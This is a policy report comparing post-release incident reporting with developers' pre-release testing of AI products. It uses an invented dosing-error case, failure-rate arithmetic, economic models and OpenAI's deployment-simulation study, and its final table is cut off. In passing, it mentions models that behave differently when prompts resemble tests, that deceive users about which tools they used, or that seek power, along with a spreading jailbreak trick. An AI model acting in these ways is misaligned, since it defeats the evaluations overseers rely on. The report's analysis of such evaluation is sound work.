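# Reporting AI Errors After Release and Testing Before It

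## What testing before release and reporting after it are each meant to do

Companies that build AI products test them before release. They mostly run the tests themselves, on tasks they choose, and they decide what to publish. In the last few years, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have also required developers to report certain serious failures to a public authority once people are using the product. Makers of medicines, medical devices and aircraft have faced similar rules for much longer.

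Counting errors after release may reduce reliance on the tests done beforehand, depending on what relying on a test means and whether developers actually send the reports.

### What developers do before release

Internal testing means tests that a developer runs or commissions on its own product before release and whose results it controls. For a chatbot, it usually includes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare versions of a model. It also includes red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to get the product to do something it shouldn't. Many developers then run a staged trial, giving the product to employees or a small group of customers before everyone else.

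These methods are useful, but they mostly catch failures that somebody has already thought of, and a pass covers only what was tested. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, write that the methods miss new behaviors, attacks, and uses nobody planned for. Fixed benchmarks make comparison easy, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, point out that many of the most serious risks are found through hands-on probing and observation of real use. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, note that a model can also behave differently once someone connects it to a web browser or another AI system.

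Another problem is that outsiders see only what the developer shows them. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that the company runs the evaluation, picks the method, defines what counts as harmful and publishes the result, without needing a third party to confirm any of it. Researchers studying a social media feed could at least collect public posts. Only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so an outside auditor has to ask users to donate theirs. Some companies let outside researchers in, but the companies can withdraw that access. Belli recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, while they were studying its political advertising.

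*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they do to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their products once people use them. These scores are two years old and practice may have changed since, but the lowest of the three is for the information that reporting laws are meant to bring out.

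### One error, from first sign to new test

An invented case shows how monitoring is supposed to work. A company sells an assistant that tells parents how much fever medicine to give a child. Before release, it passed a benchmark of 2,000 dosing questions, all of which gave the child's weight in kilograms. Some parents enter the weight in pounds, and the assistant sometimes ignores the unit. For a child who weighs 22 pounds, or about 10 kilograms, it then calculates a dose for 22 kilograms, which is more than double the right amount.

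Someone first has to detect the error. The company's automatic filters look for abusive or forbidden content, and a confident wrong number is neither, so the first sign is a message from a parent whose child is in hospital. That is not far-fetched. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. (Those were operational faults; the share for wrong medical answers could be quite different.)

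Next, the company's staff must judge whether the event meets the reporting threshold, the legal test for when the company has to report. If the threshold is serious harm to health, they must decide whether the child's illness was serious and whether the assistant caused it. They work for a company that would prefer the event not to meet the threshold. They also face a reporting deadline, counted from a defined moment such as the day the company became aware of the event.

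If an error must be reported, the company tells the authority what happened, when, and with which version of the product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. But most of the forms that outsiders can use to report flaws ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

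To investigate, engineers then need the original conversation and a record of recent design changes. If the company deleted the conversation to protect the parent's privacy, they may be unable to go further. Suppose the company kept it and the engineers find the cause. They correct the error by making the assistant ask for the unit and warning parents who received a dose after giving a weight in pounds. Finally, they add 300 questions with weights in pounds to the benchmark, and the next version has to pass them.

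An error improves internal testing only when the company writes new test questions based on it. That step is easy to skip, and a duty to report doesn't by itself require it. A company can patch the assistant and tell the authority but never write the questions, and then the mistake may well return with the next model.

### Flaws, near misses, incidents and complaints

People often confuse the terms flaw, near miss, incident and complaint. In the dosing assistant example, the mishandling of pounds is a flaw, a weakness that exists from the day of release even if no parent has yet typed a weight in pounds. If a parent shows the doubled dose to a pharmacist, who catches the error, that is a near miss. The child in hospital is an incident that caused harm. A complaint is what a user tells the company, such as "the app gives odd numbers", and it might point to any of these or to a misread label.

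"Incident" here means any event in which a product caused harm or could have done so, including near misses. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts only events that led to harm, while the public AI Incident Database also includes near-harm events, and reporting laws use their own definitions. If pharmacists catch 40 doubled doses for every one that makes a child ill, there is one incident under the narrow definition and 41 under the broad one. High-risk industries such as aviation deliberately collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

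Monitoring, reporting and recall are also separate activities. Monitoring means that the developer collects and analyzes data on how the product behaves in use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), this includes comparing real outcomes with earlier risk analyses, which comes close to evaluating the internal tests. Reporting means sending information to an authority. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), call it passive because the authority waits for others to send information instead of looking for it. Recall means withdrawing the product or forcing a fix, which for software might mean switching off a feature.

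A company that monitors its product closely may still tell nobody what it finds, and even a thousand reports to an authority may not lead to a recall. Stein and Dunlop write that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes what happens after a report as one of seven dimensions of the design. Some authorities may already have the power to act. Gailmard and colleagues observe that US regulators of medical devices, consumer protection and road safety have recall or enforcement powers that cover products containing AI. Those regulators often don't know where the problems are.

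### Three meanings of "reliance"

"Reliance on internal testing" can mean how far outsiders must trust the developer's results, how much testing is needed before release, or how much testing developers choose to do. These meanings are easily confused, but answering a question about one doesn't answer it for the other two.

Suppose the company that sells the dosing assistant advertises one wrong dose per 10,000 answers, and the law requires it to report every wrong dose it confirms. In a year, the assistant gives ten million answers. The advertised rate implies about 1,000 wrong doses, but the authority has received 6,000 reports. The reports solve the problem of trust, because a hospital choosing between assistants no longer has to rely on the company's own figure.

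It is still unclear how much testing the product needed. A regulator might decide that 2,000 questions were far too few and demand 20,000, or that 2,000 are enough because wrong doses are discovered so quickly once the product is in use. The company's response is also uncertain. It might test more out of embarrassment, or cut the testing team on the assumption that customers will find the errors for free.

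For the highest-risk medical devices, American law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider whether controls after release can reduce the data on effectiveness that it would otherwise require before approval. The FDA's *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* (2015) explains that the agency may, for instance, accept a smaller trial if the device meets an unmet need and the manufacturer must run a study afterwards. The overall standard for approval stays the same. The rule hardly changes how much the FDA has to trust the manufacturer, since the agency must still believe the trial that the manufacturer ran.

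Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could be exempt from some mandatory reporting if it does enough verifiable testing before release and publishes a summary. Device law does the reverse, allowing less testing before release where there are later controls. Both ideas treat the two safeguards as substitutes, meaning that more of one lowers the value of the other. They could also be complements, where more of one raises the value of the other, because testers can learn from reports what to test, and good tests help investigators make sense of reports. If so, the Californian exemption would remove the reports that could reveal whether the testing had been good enough.

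### The case for reporting

In *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho argue that the most serious risks of advanced AI often emerge only after release. ("Adverse event" is the medical term for roughly what others call an incident.) Private companies hold most of the information about these risks, they argue, and governments that don't collect it have to guess. They cite social media as a warning, since nobody required platforms to report harms systematically and policymakers reacted only once there was a crisis. They consider testing before release important but not enough.

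Bommasani and colleagues add practical reasons for reporting. Without listing every possible danger in advance, a regulator can define reportable events by their outcome, such as injury or financial loss, and so learn of causes it didn't foresee. Pooled reports can expose a weakness that several products share. Bommasani and colleagues also think reporting places little burden on developers, who have to do it only when something goes wrong.

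The claim about cost looks like the shakiest of these, at least for the government. The same report cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though it predicts far larger benefits. It also acknowledges that under-reporting, the share of reportable events that never reach the authority, can be high even where the law requires reports, as with reactions to vaccines. Developers that look harder for errors will find more to report, which weakens their incentive to look. The remedies it proposes include a safe harbor, a rule that shields those who report promptly from some penalties, and starting with a narrow list of reportable harms.

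Gailmard, Spence and Ho also helped write the California report, so the two documents are closer to one source than to two independent ones. Both rely heavily on analogies with medicine, transport and cybersecurity.

### The worry about users as test subjects

Someone has to be harmed before anyone can report the harm. In the invented case, a child went to hospital before anyone wrote a test question that used pounds.

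Since the first wave of chatbots, critics have objected that AI companies experiment on the public. When Google released its Bard chatbot in 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute complained that companies were "experimenting in the wild" instead of taking time to reduce risks first. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI should not aim ChatGPT at minors until it could prove the product safe for them, and objected to "uncontrolled experiments on kids". University researchers need an ethics board's approval to experiment on people. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, complains that AI companies experiment constantly without any such check.

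The most detailed version of this objection concerns medical devices. In its *Comments Opposing FDA's Draft Guidance On Postmarket Safety And Effectiveness Data*, the Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition opposed the draft of the FDA policy described above. It said that companies start the promised follow-up studies late, recruit too few patients and lose track of many of them, and that the FDA rarely penalizes the companies. It cited metal-on-metal hip implants, which were a variation on a familiar device and injured thousands of people, and argued that trials before release would have revealed the danger. The FDA acknowledges part of this in its guidance, which includes a warning that patients could be harmed if the later data never arrive.

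These are advocates' comments, and they don't measure how often follow-up fails. The coalition also accepted later data as the right way to study long-term effects and very rare risks. It objects to using later evidence to replace earlier evidence, so its disagreement with the supporters of reporting is narrower than it sounds.

No regulator sets a minimum amount of testing before release for most chatbots, so a duty to report errors would have little required testing to replace. Users are already test subjects, and the duty would at least get some of the results recorded. Reporting could still replace testing that developers do voluntarily, if they choose to test less because they expect to hear about errors later.

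AI medical devices are a harder case because they may need FDA approval or clearance before release. In 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on how to evaluate generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterward. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, the FDA's ideas include benchmarks followed by confirmation in the clinic, and later monitoring that extends to the general-purpose model underlying the device. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, wants makers to monitor devices after release by periodically rerunning their existing tests.

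### Where evidence could come from

Economists have used models to work out when more checking after release justifies less checking before it, given assumptions that only data can test. Other studies measure how well developers' test results predict a product's performance in use, and so how far those results can be trusted. Natural experiments, where a rule or a fact changed for some firms and not for others, are the best guide to cause and effect, but they come from stents, data breaches and workplace safety rather than AI. Reporting records for AI medical devices and automated vehicles do cover AI products, but they omit anything that nobody reported.

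Statutes set out what developers must do, but the enforcement files of older product-safety regulators are more informative about what happens to a firm that fails to report a problem. Case reports can trace a single AI error through every stage, but even a large number of them can't establish an error rate. Reviews of reporting systems in other industries are much broader, but they compare settings as different as hospitals and airlines.

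## Models of how much to test before release and how much to learn after

A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no failures can conclude that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a result. It also shows why some faults are far easier to find after release. Economists' models also include other factors, such as the cost of withdrawing a product and the reasons a company may have for not looking for faults.

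### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose every conversation with a chatbot has the same small chance, p, of going badly wrong. Suppose also that conversations are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

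(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes 10,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail 30,000 times a day.

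Doctors have worried about this for decades. As *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts, Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't mean the risk is zero. In 1995, Eypasch and colleagues recommended publishing an upper bound on the risk of surgical complications that hadn't happened yet.

Self-driving cars are the standard modern example. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats one failure per 100 million miles as the safety of an average human driver. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a failure to show that its cars are that safe. Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles when *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) appeared. Even with no failures in 20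 million miles, the upper bound on the cars' failure rate would have been 15 times the human driver's rate.

Cost similarly limits how much AI agents can be tested on long tasks. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a single task in some benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of computing. At $100 a task, 10,000 tasks would cost $1 million and 30 million would cost $3 billion.

Short chats are much cheaper to test. If a simulated conversation costs one cent, 30 million of them cost $300,000, which a large developer could easily pay. But the failures would be hard to recognize. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10 million and an automatic grader wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, the developer would have to find about three real failures among 30,000 false alarms.

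### The same fault after release

Suppose a chatbot has a fault that causes harm in 1 of every 10 million conversations. Before release, the developer runs 10,000 test conversations that resemble real use. The expected number of failures is 0.001, so the chance of seeing even one is about 0.1%. Even if the developer runs the test honestly and well, it will almost certainly miss the fault.

After release, the chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day and fails in about 10 of them. If users report 5% of those failures, they send an average of 0.5 reports a day, or 3.5 a week. The chance of at least one report in the first week is 1 − e^(−3.5), or about 97%. By the end of that week, the chatbot has failed about 70 times.

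The 5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of failures reported | Average number of failures up to the first report | Chance of a report within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 20 | 97% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7% |

The middle column is one divided by the share reported, so it doesn't depend on the number of users or on how rare the fault is. A chatbot with a thousandth of the traffic would take more than five years to receive its first report, but on average it would still have failed 20 times by then.

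Whether 20 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If the fault makes the chatbot misquote a refund policy, annoying 20 customers is an acceptable way to find something that the test would have missed 999 times out of 1,000. But a fault that helps someone release a dangerous pathogen may cause a catastrophe the first time it occurs. Reporting every failure wouldn't help, because the report would arrive after the harm.

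Reports of near misses can partly solve this problem. If 40 near misses come before the first real harm and each has an independent 5% chance of being reported, the authority has an 87% chance of hearing about at least one before that harm occurs. This works only if someone recognizes the near misses and the reporting rule covers them.

Random testing doesn't solve the problem of irreversible harm either, since it had only a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. Targeted testing does much better. Suppose the fault almost never appears in ordinary conversations but appears in one in ten dosing questions that give the child's weight in pounds. Testing thirty such questions would find it 96% of the time. But testers have to think of using pounds first, and one of the main uses of reports is to give them ideas like this.

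The calculation also assumes that an error is discovered as soon as it is reported. In practice, a report may be one of thousands of complaints, and someone still has to recognize the pattern and find the cause. The 97% is therefore best read as the chance that the error has been reported.

### Repeated questions, bursts and new versions

Independence is a strong assumption that can fail both before and after release. Suppose the 10,000 test conversations consist of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times. If the rewordings nearly always succeed or fail together, the developer has run closer to 100 trials, and the upper bound is about 3% instead of 0.03%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI systems that sort things into two classes, and states that it assumes independence for convenience.

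Failures in use can also come in bursts. The average of 10 failures a day might come from a trick for bypassing safeguards that spreads online about once a month and causes 300 failures in a day. The chance of such a burst in any given week is about 20%, so the 97% figure would be far too high. But when a burst did come, about 15 reports would arrive together and be hard to miss.

Developers also keep changing their products, and clean results for one version are weaker evidence about the next. Researchers studying self-driving cars are still working out how much weaker. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts 80% confident in a safety claim. After 200 clean runs in a new setting, the assessor is 84.4% confident. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old setting raises this only to about 89.9%, and further runs from the old setting add very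 little.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method that combines testing with use. A company starts with a small deployment and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. In the chatbot example, a release to 1% of users would still lead to an average of 20 failures before the first report, but it would reduce the number that occur while engineers fix the fault. If the fix takes a week, a full release causes 70 more failures in that time, while the small one causes fewer than one. The disadvantage is that 20 failures would take 200 days at that scale. Staged release therefore works well for catching fairly common faults but is slow to catch very rare ones.

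### When it makes sense to release first

The arithmetic takes the decision to release as given. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) ask when a regulator should allow a risky activity to learn from it. Their main example is company mergers, but they also discuss drugs and genetically modified organisms.

Their model has a firm and a regulator. The regulator first decides whether to block the activity. If it goes ahead, everyone learns after one period whether it helps or harms society, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo it, at a cost. If the regulator leaves it alone, the benefit or harm continues for a second, usually longer, period. The expected value of allowing it is

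W = E[θ] + n × P(keep) × E[θ | keep] − k × P(undo)

Here θ is the benefit to society per period (negative if the activity is harmful), n is the length of the second period compared with the first, and k is the cost of undoing the activity. The regulator undoes it only when the future harm, −nθ, exceeds k.

Suppose a product has a 40% chance of being worth $1 million a year to society and a 60% chance of costing society $1 million a year. Its expected value in the first year is −$0.2 million, so a regulator who considered only that year would block it. But if the product is good, its benefits will continue for another five years, and if it is bad, the regulator can remove it for $1 million. In millions, the expected total is −0.2 + (5 × 0.4) − (0.6 × 1) = 1.2, so the regulator should allow the release. If removal costs more than $3 million, the total is negative and the regulator should block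 the product.

The basic theoretical case for substitution is therefore that the cheaper it is to undo a release, the less the regulator needs to know beforehand. In the model, that case fails when a bad product does enough harm before anyone can act on what they learn. If a bad product in the example instead does $10 million of damage in its first year, the total is −5.6 + 2 = −3.6 even if removal is free, so the regulator should block the product.

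Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that the truth becomes public after release, which is a generous assumption for AI. In the original example, if the regulator discovers a bad product only half of the time and otherwise leaves it on the market, the value of allowing the release drops from $1.2 million to zero. So a regulator that accepts less testing because it can act later is relying on somebody to tell it what went wrong. A duty to report is one way to get that information, but it won't work if most firms ignore it.

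Firms can also influence the cost of reversing a decision. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a firm that can choose this cost will set it higher than is best for society, partly because a higher cost makes reversal less likely. They point to Facebook, which began to integrate its platform with WhatsApp's, making a later breakup more expensive. An AI developer could do something similar by building its model into the software that hospitals or offices depend on. In the model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), companies that buy AI monitor less as switching becomes harder, since a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave has less use for evidence that the product is failing.

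In the model, a firm that expects a regulator to reverse its decision later may also choose not to start, even if the activity would probably benefit society. The regulator can then do better by reviewing the activity once at the start and promising not to intervene afterward. Such a promise is hard to reconcile with continuing to learn from reports.

### How strict approval should be

In *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022), evidence about a product builds up gradually, both before and after release. The product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Testing before release costs money for as long as it lasts and produces noisy evidence, which changes the estimated chance that the product is good. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime.

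A decision-maker who counted everyone's gains and losses would set three cut-offs for the chance that the project is good. To use invented figures, they might abandon the project if that chance falls to 20%, release it if the chance rises to 80%, and withdraw it from the market if the chance later falls to 40%.

The firm has different incentives. Henry and colleagues assume it earns the same whether the product is good or bad, because customers can't tell, so without regulation it would release the product at once and never withdraw it. They compare three ways of changing that. Under liability, the firm pays for as long as a bad product stays on the market. Under withdrawal regulation, an authority removes the product when the evidence against it is strong enough. Under authorization, the authority also decides when the product may go on sale.

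The best policy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. A firm that keeps nearly all of the benefit will spend too long testing projects it should abandon. Liability discourages this, and the authority can leave the approval and withdrawal cut-offs at their ideal levels. When most of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine, the firm gives up too early. The authority should then drop liability and lower both cut-offs to make the project worth pursuing for the firm.

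This leads to the conclusion that authorization, where authorities use it, should be lenient if they can also impose liability. Without liability, authorization for products that bring little benefit to outsiders should be stricter than the ideal.

A lenient authority in this model approves the product on weaker evidence and also waits for worse news before withdrawing it. By contrast, supporters of faster release usually promise closer supervision later in exchange for less testing. The model doesn't support that combination, because strict supervision after release would discourage the same firms that lenient approval is meant to encourage.

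Another of their results is more encouraging for regulators who hope supervision will lead to more testing. Under withdrawal regulation, a firm whose product is near the withdrawal cut-off always does some testing, however expensive testing is. If it released the product immediately, a little bad news would force it to withdraw the product, so it prefers to start from a safer position. In this case the two safeguards are complements, because a credible threat of withdrawal gives a firm a reason to test when it otherwise wouldn't.

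Henry and colleagues argue that actual regulation fits their predictions. They give the example of aircraft certification, where the US aviation regulator delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. They cite an audit that found one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, and the Boeing 737 MAX, which went from first flight to certification in 394 days. The US government grounded the 737 MAX after two of them crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The example shows that regulators are lenient, but it gives little reason to think they should be.

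For AI, much would depend on how much outsiders benefit. A developer could say that its model is like a vaccine because cheap expertise helps everyone. The model could equally be like an ordinary product whose customers pay for what they get. The theory can't settle which comparison is right, and the developer has an obvious interest in the answer.

### A regulator that does its job too well

In *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus ask whether the firm or the regulator should look for harm. They address AI more directly, citing OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on long-term risks. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing resources but never provided them.

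In one model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating what harm it might do. Spending 30% on investigation gives the firm a 30% chance of discovering the harm but makes it less likely to succeed in developing the product. The result of the investigation becomes public. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. When the firm has discovered the harm, the regulator chooses between a ban and a fine that leaves the product on sale. Otherwise, the regulator can pay for its own investigation or try to ban the product as a precaution.

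Figueroa and colleagues first work out how much investigation by the firm and the regulator would be best for society. When a product's social value is low compared with its expected harm, the firm should do most of the investigating, because little is lost if the product fails. As the value rises, the regulator should gradually take over. The two investigations are substitutes over this range. Once the value exceeds the expected harm, both the firm and the regulator should investigate less as the value rises further, since the product is probably worth having anyway.

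Figueroa and colleagues say that the investigations become complements at that point, but by this unusual use of the word they mean only that both efforts fall together. They don't mean that either makes the other more valuable, so the result is not evidence that testing and reporting reinforce each other.

More troublingly, they show that if the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently after release, the firm spends nothing on looking for harm beforehand. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator will allow the product when nobody knows how harmful it is, so discovering the harm would only get the firm fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is. The firm still gains nothing by investigating, because the regulator needs the prospect of maximum fines to investigate as much as it should, and those fines take all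 of the firm's profit.

The rules can get the firm to investigate only by making the regulator's decisions worse. For products with large expected harm, the rules can limit fines, and in some cases the regulator's budget, while allowing bans without proof. The firm then investigates to avoid an unjustified ban. In one set of simulations, the product's social value is fixed at 2. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation, but it spends nothing under the best workable rules. When the expected harm is 1.65, distorting the regulator's decisions is worthwhile, and the firm spends 38%.

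Competition makes each firm search less for harm. In another simulation, a firm without rivals spends 47.5% of its resources on finding harm. With one rival and a race that depends mostly on effort, each firm spends nothing. If luck matters more, each spends up to about 31%, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is slightly higher than with a single firm. This result depends on each firm's findings becoming public, which seems optimistic for rival AI companies.

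### Products that developers can fix

The assumption that a regulator can act only after release fits most chatbots well, though not AI medical devices that need approval or clearance first. Figueroa and colleagues focus on products that nobody can easily modify once the harm is known, such as asbestos and tobacco, and that assumption fits chatbots badly. They also include social media platforms among these products, which is debatable.

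A developer can often modify an AI product. If the company behind the dosing assistant discovers the problem with pounds before release, it can make the assistant ask for the unit. Finding the fault early lets the company prevent the harm and avoid the fine, instead of only exposing it to the fine. The result that efficient regulation ends all early investigation should therefore apply less to AI, at least for faults that are cheap to repair. It applies better to a capability that is dangerous in itself and hard to remove without making the product useless.

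A company that can easily fix a product after release has less reason to fix it beforehand. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model a software company that chooses when to release and how much to spend on patches. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million. A larger market therefore gives the company a reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and patch afterwards, as the 2006 version of the paper explains. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, this incentive would be very strong.

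Customers may still benefit from an early release. In the same model, a monopolist releases software later and with fewer bugs than is best for society, once the losses to waiting customers are counted. This conclusion considers only the effects on the company and its customers, so it may not hold if the bugs hurt other people.

Most chatbots run on the developer's own servers, an arrangement covered by *Patching the Cloud* (2015). It finds that a company hosting its own software does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them, even though hosting makes it bear more of the cost of defects. Hosting also makes a release easy to withdraw. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. The cost of undoing such a release may be close to infinite, and Ottaviani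 and Wickelgren's argument for caution then applies in full.

Customers' error reports can also directly replace a company's own testing. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, assume that the company stops looking for bugs on the day of release and that only users find them afterward. The rate of discovery grows with the number of users and the share who agree to send reports. Better reporting often means earlier release, but sometimes the company does better to wait, because each bug that customers find also costs money to process and may damage its reputation.

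These models come from ordinary software, where reporting can be automatic. August and Niculescu mention that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010. A chatbot doesn't crash when it tells parents the wrong dose of medicine for their child, so a person has to notice the error and decide to report it. AI companies may have the same incentive as other software companies to let customers find errors, but a less reliable way of hearing about them.

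### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, ask whether a duty to disclose risks makes companies prefer not to learn about them, since a company can't report what it doesn't know. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. Under voluntary disclosure, it publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are only moderately suspicious of silence, because the firm may not have run the test. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm has to publish whatever it finds.

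Suppose a firm must disclose any test result, and everyone knows this. It earns $7 million if it doesn't test. If it tests, it is equally likely to earn $12 million after a good result or $4 million after a bad one, which averages $8 million, so it will pay up to $1 million for the test. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that reports nothing earns $6.5 million, because customers are a little suspicious that it is hiding a bad result. Testing then brings in $12 million after a good result and $6.5 million after a bad one, which the firm can hide, for an average of $9.25 million. The firm will now pay up to $2.75 million for the test, so it would buy a $2 million test only if it could hide the result.

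Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. Mandatory disclosure discourages testing, but customers clearly benefit from learning what firms already know. The two rules have the same effect if the firm must compensate everyone for any harm, regardless of fault, because customers then no longer care about the risk. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, mandatory disclosure still discourages testing.

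Unlike the disclosure in this model, an incident report usually concerns an event that has already happened, and it goes to an authority that may keep it confidential. A firm can decline to run a test, but it can't prevent a customer from being hurt or from telling a journalist. The discouraging effect should therefore be stronger when monitoring would reveal hidden harms than when accidents would become public anyway. It should be strongest where a law also requires firms to report bad results from their own tests.

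The effect disappears if the government can require the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this thoroughly. They cite a US rule that requires bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with anyone heavier.

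## Measurements of how well developers' tests predict behaviour in use

The calculations so far assume that test conversations resemble real ones. Some researchers have checked this assumption by measuring the same failures again after release or by having someone other than the developer measure them. OpenAI has done this for its chatbots, and hospital researchers for an alarm that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

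A test can mislead in three ways. The developer may run too few trials to see a rare failure, the test questions may differ from what users ask, or the model may behave differently when a prompt resembles a test.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three uses only whether each test conversation went wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small test by also measuring each query's chance of producing the unwanted behavior, which they call its elicitation probability. Because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, the same query can produce a safe answer nearly every time and a dangerous one occasionally. For a specific dangerous answer, a developer can calculate this chance from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, even if it is one in a billion and the answer would never appear in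 a test.

Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁹ chance of producing a recipe for poison, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third. If that continues, the riskiest of 10 million queries has about a 1 in 15 chance. The developer should worry about that query, although the 10,000 test queries would almost certainly have produced only safe answers.

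The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test had used, and for behaviors as different as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. Jones and colleagues checked them against larger batches of queries, not against a product's real users. A thousandfold increase can also be small compared with a product's use. For a test of 10,000 queries, it would reach 10 million, which a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day gets through in under two and a half hours.

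To fix a rare failure, engineers need realistic examples of it as well as a forecast. *PosteriorBench* (2026) benchmarks methods of producing such examples on cost, realism and variety. No training method from earlier work beat the simple baseline of running the model until it has misbehaved enough times, then training a copy on those responses. That baseline requires the developer to have caught the failure several times already, so it is least useful for the rarest failures.

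### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to make its test questions more realistic by taking them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with conversations that users had with an earlier model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it used. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers grade real conversations with it in the same way and compare the two rates.

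The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business customers, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files.

Across 60 combinations of a misbehavior and a release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, so a forecast of no change could also have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the model with the most careful forecast, assuming no change did about as well as the simulation. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall than assuming no change, but the data didn't support this.

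The simulation was more useful when something did change. The table shows how often its forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer to the actual rate than two alternatives, an assumption of no change and an estimate from OpenAI's "challenging prompts". This standard test uses real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, and it covers only nine of the categories.

| Simulation compared with | Rate changed by less than 1.5 times | Rate changed by 1.5 times or more | All categories |
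|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | closer in 3 of 9 | closer in 8 of 11 | closer in 11 of 20 |
| Challenging prompts | closer in 2 of 5 | closer in 4 of 4 | closer in 6 of 9 |

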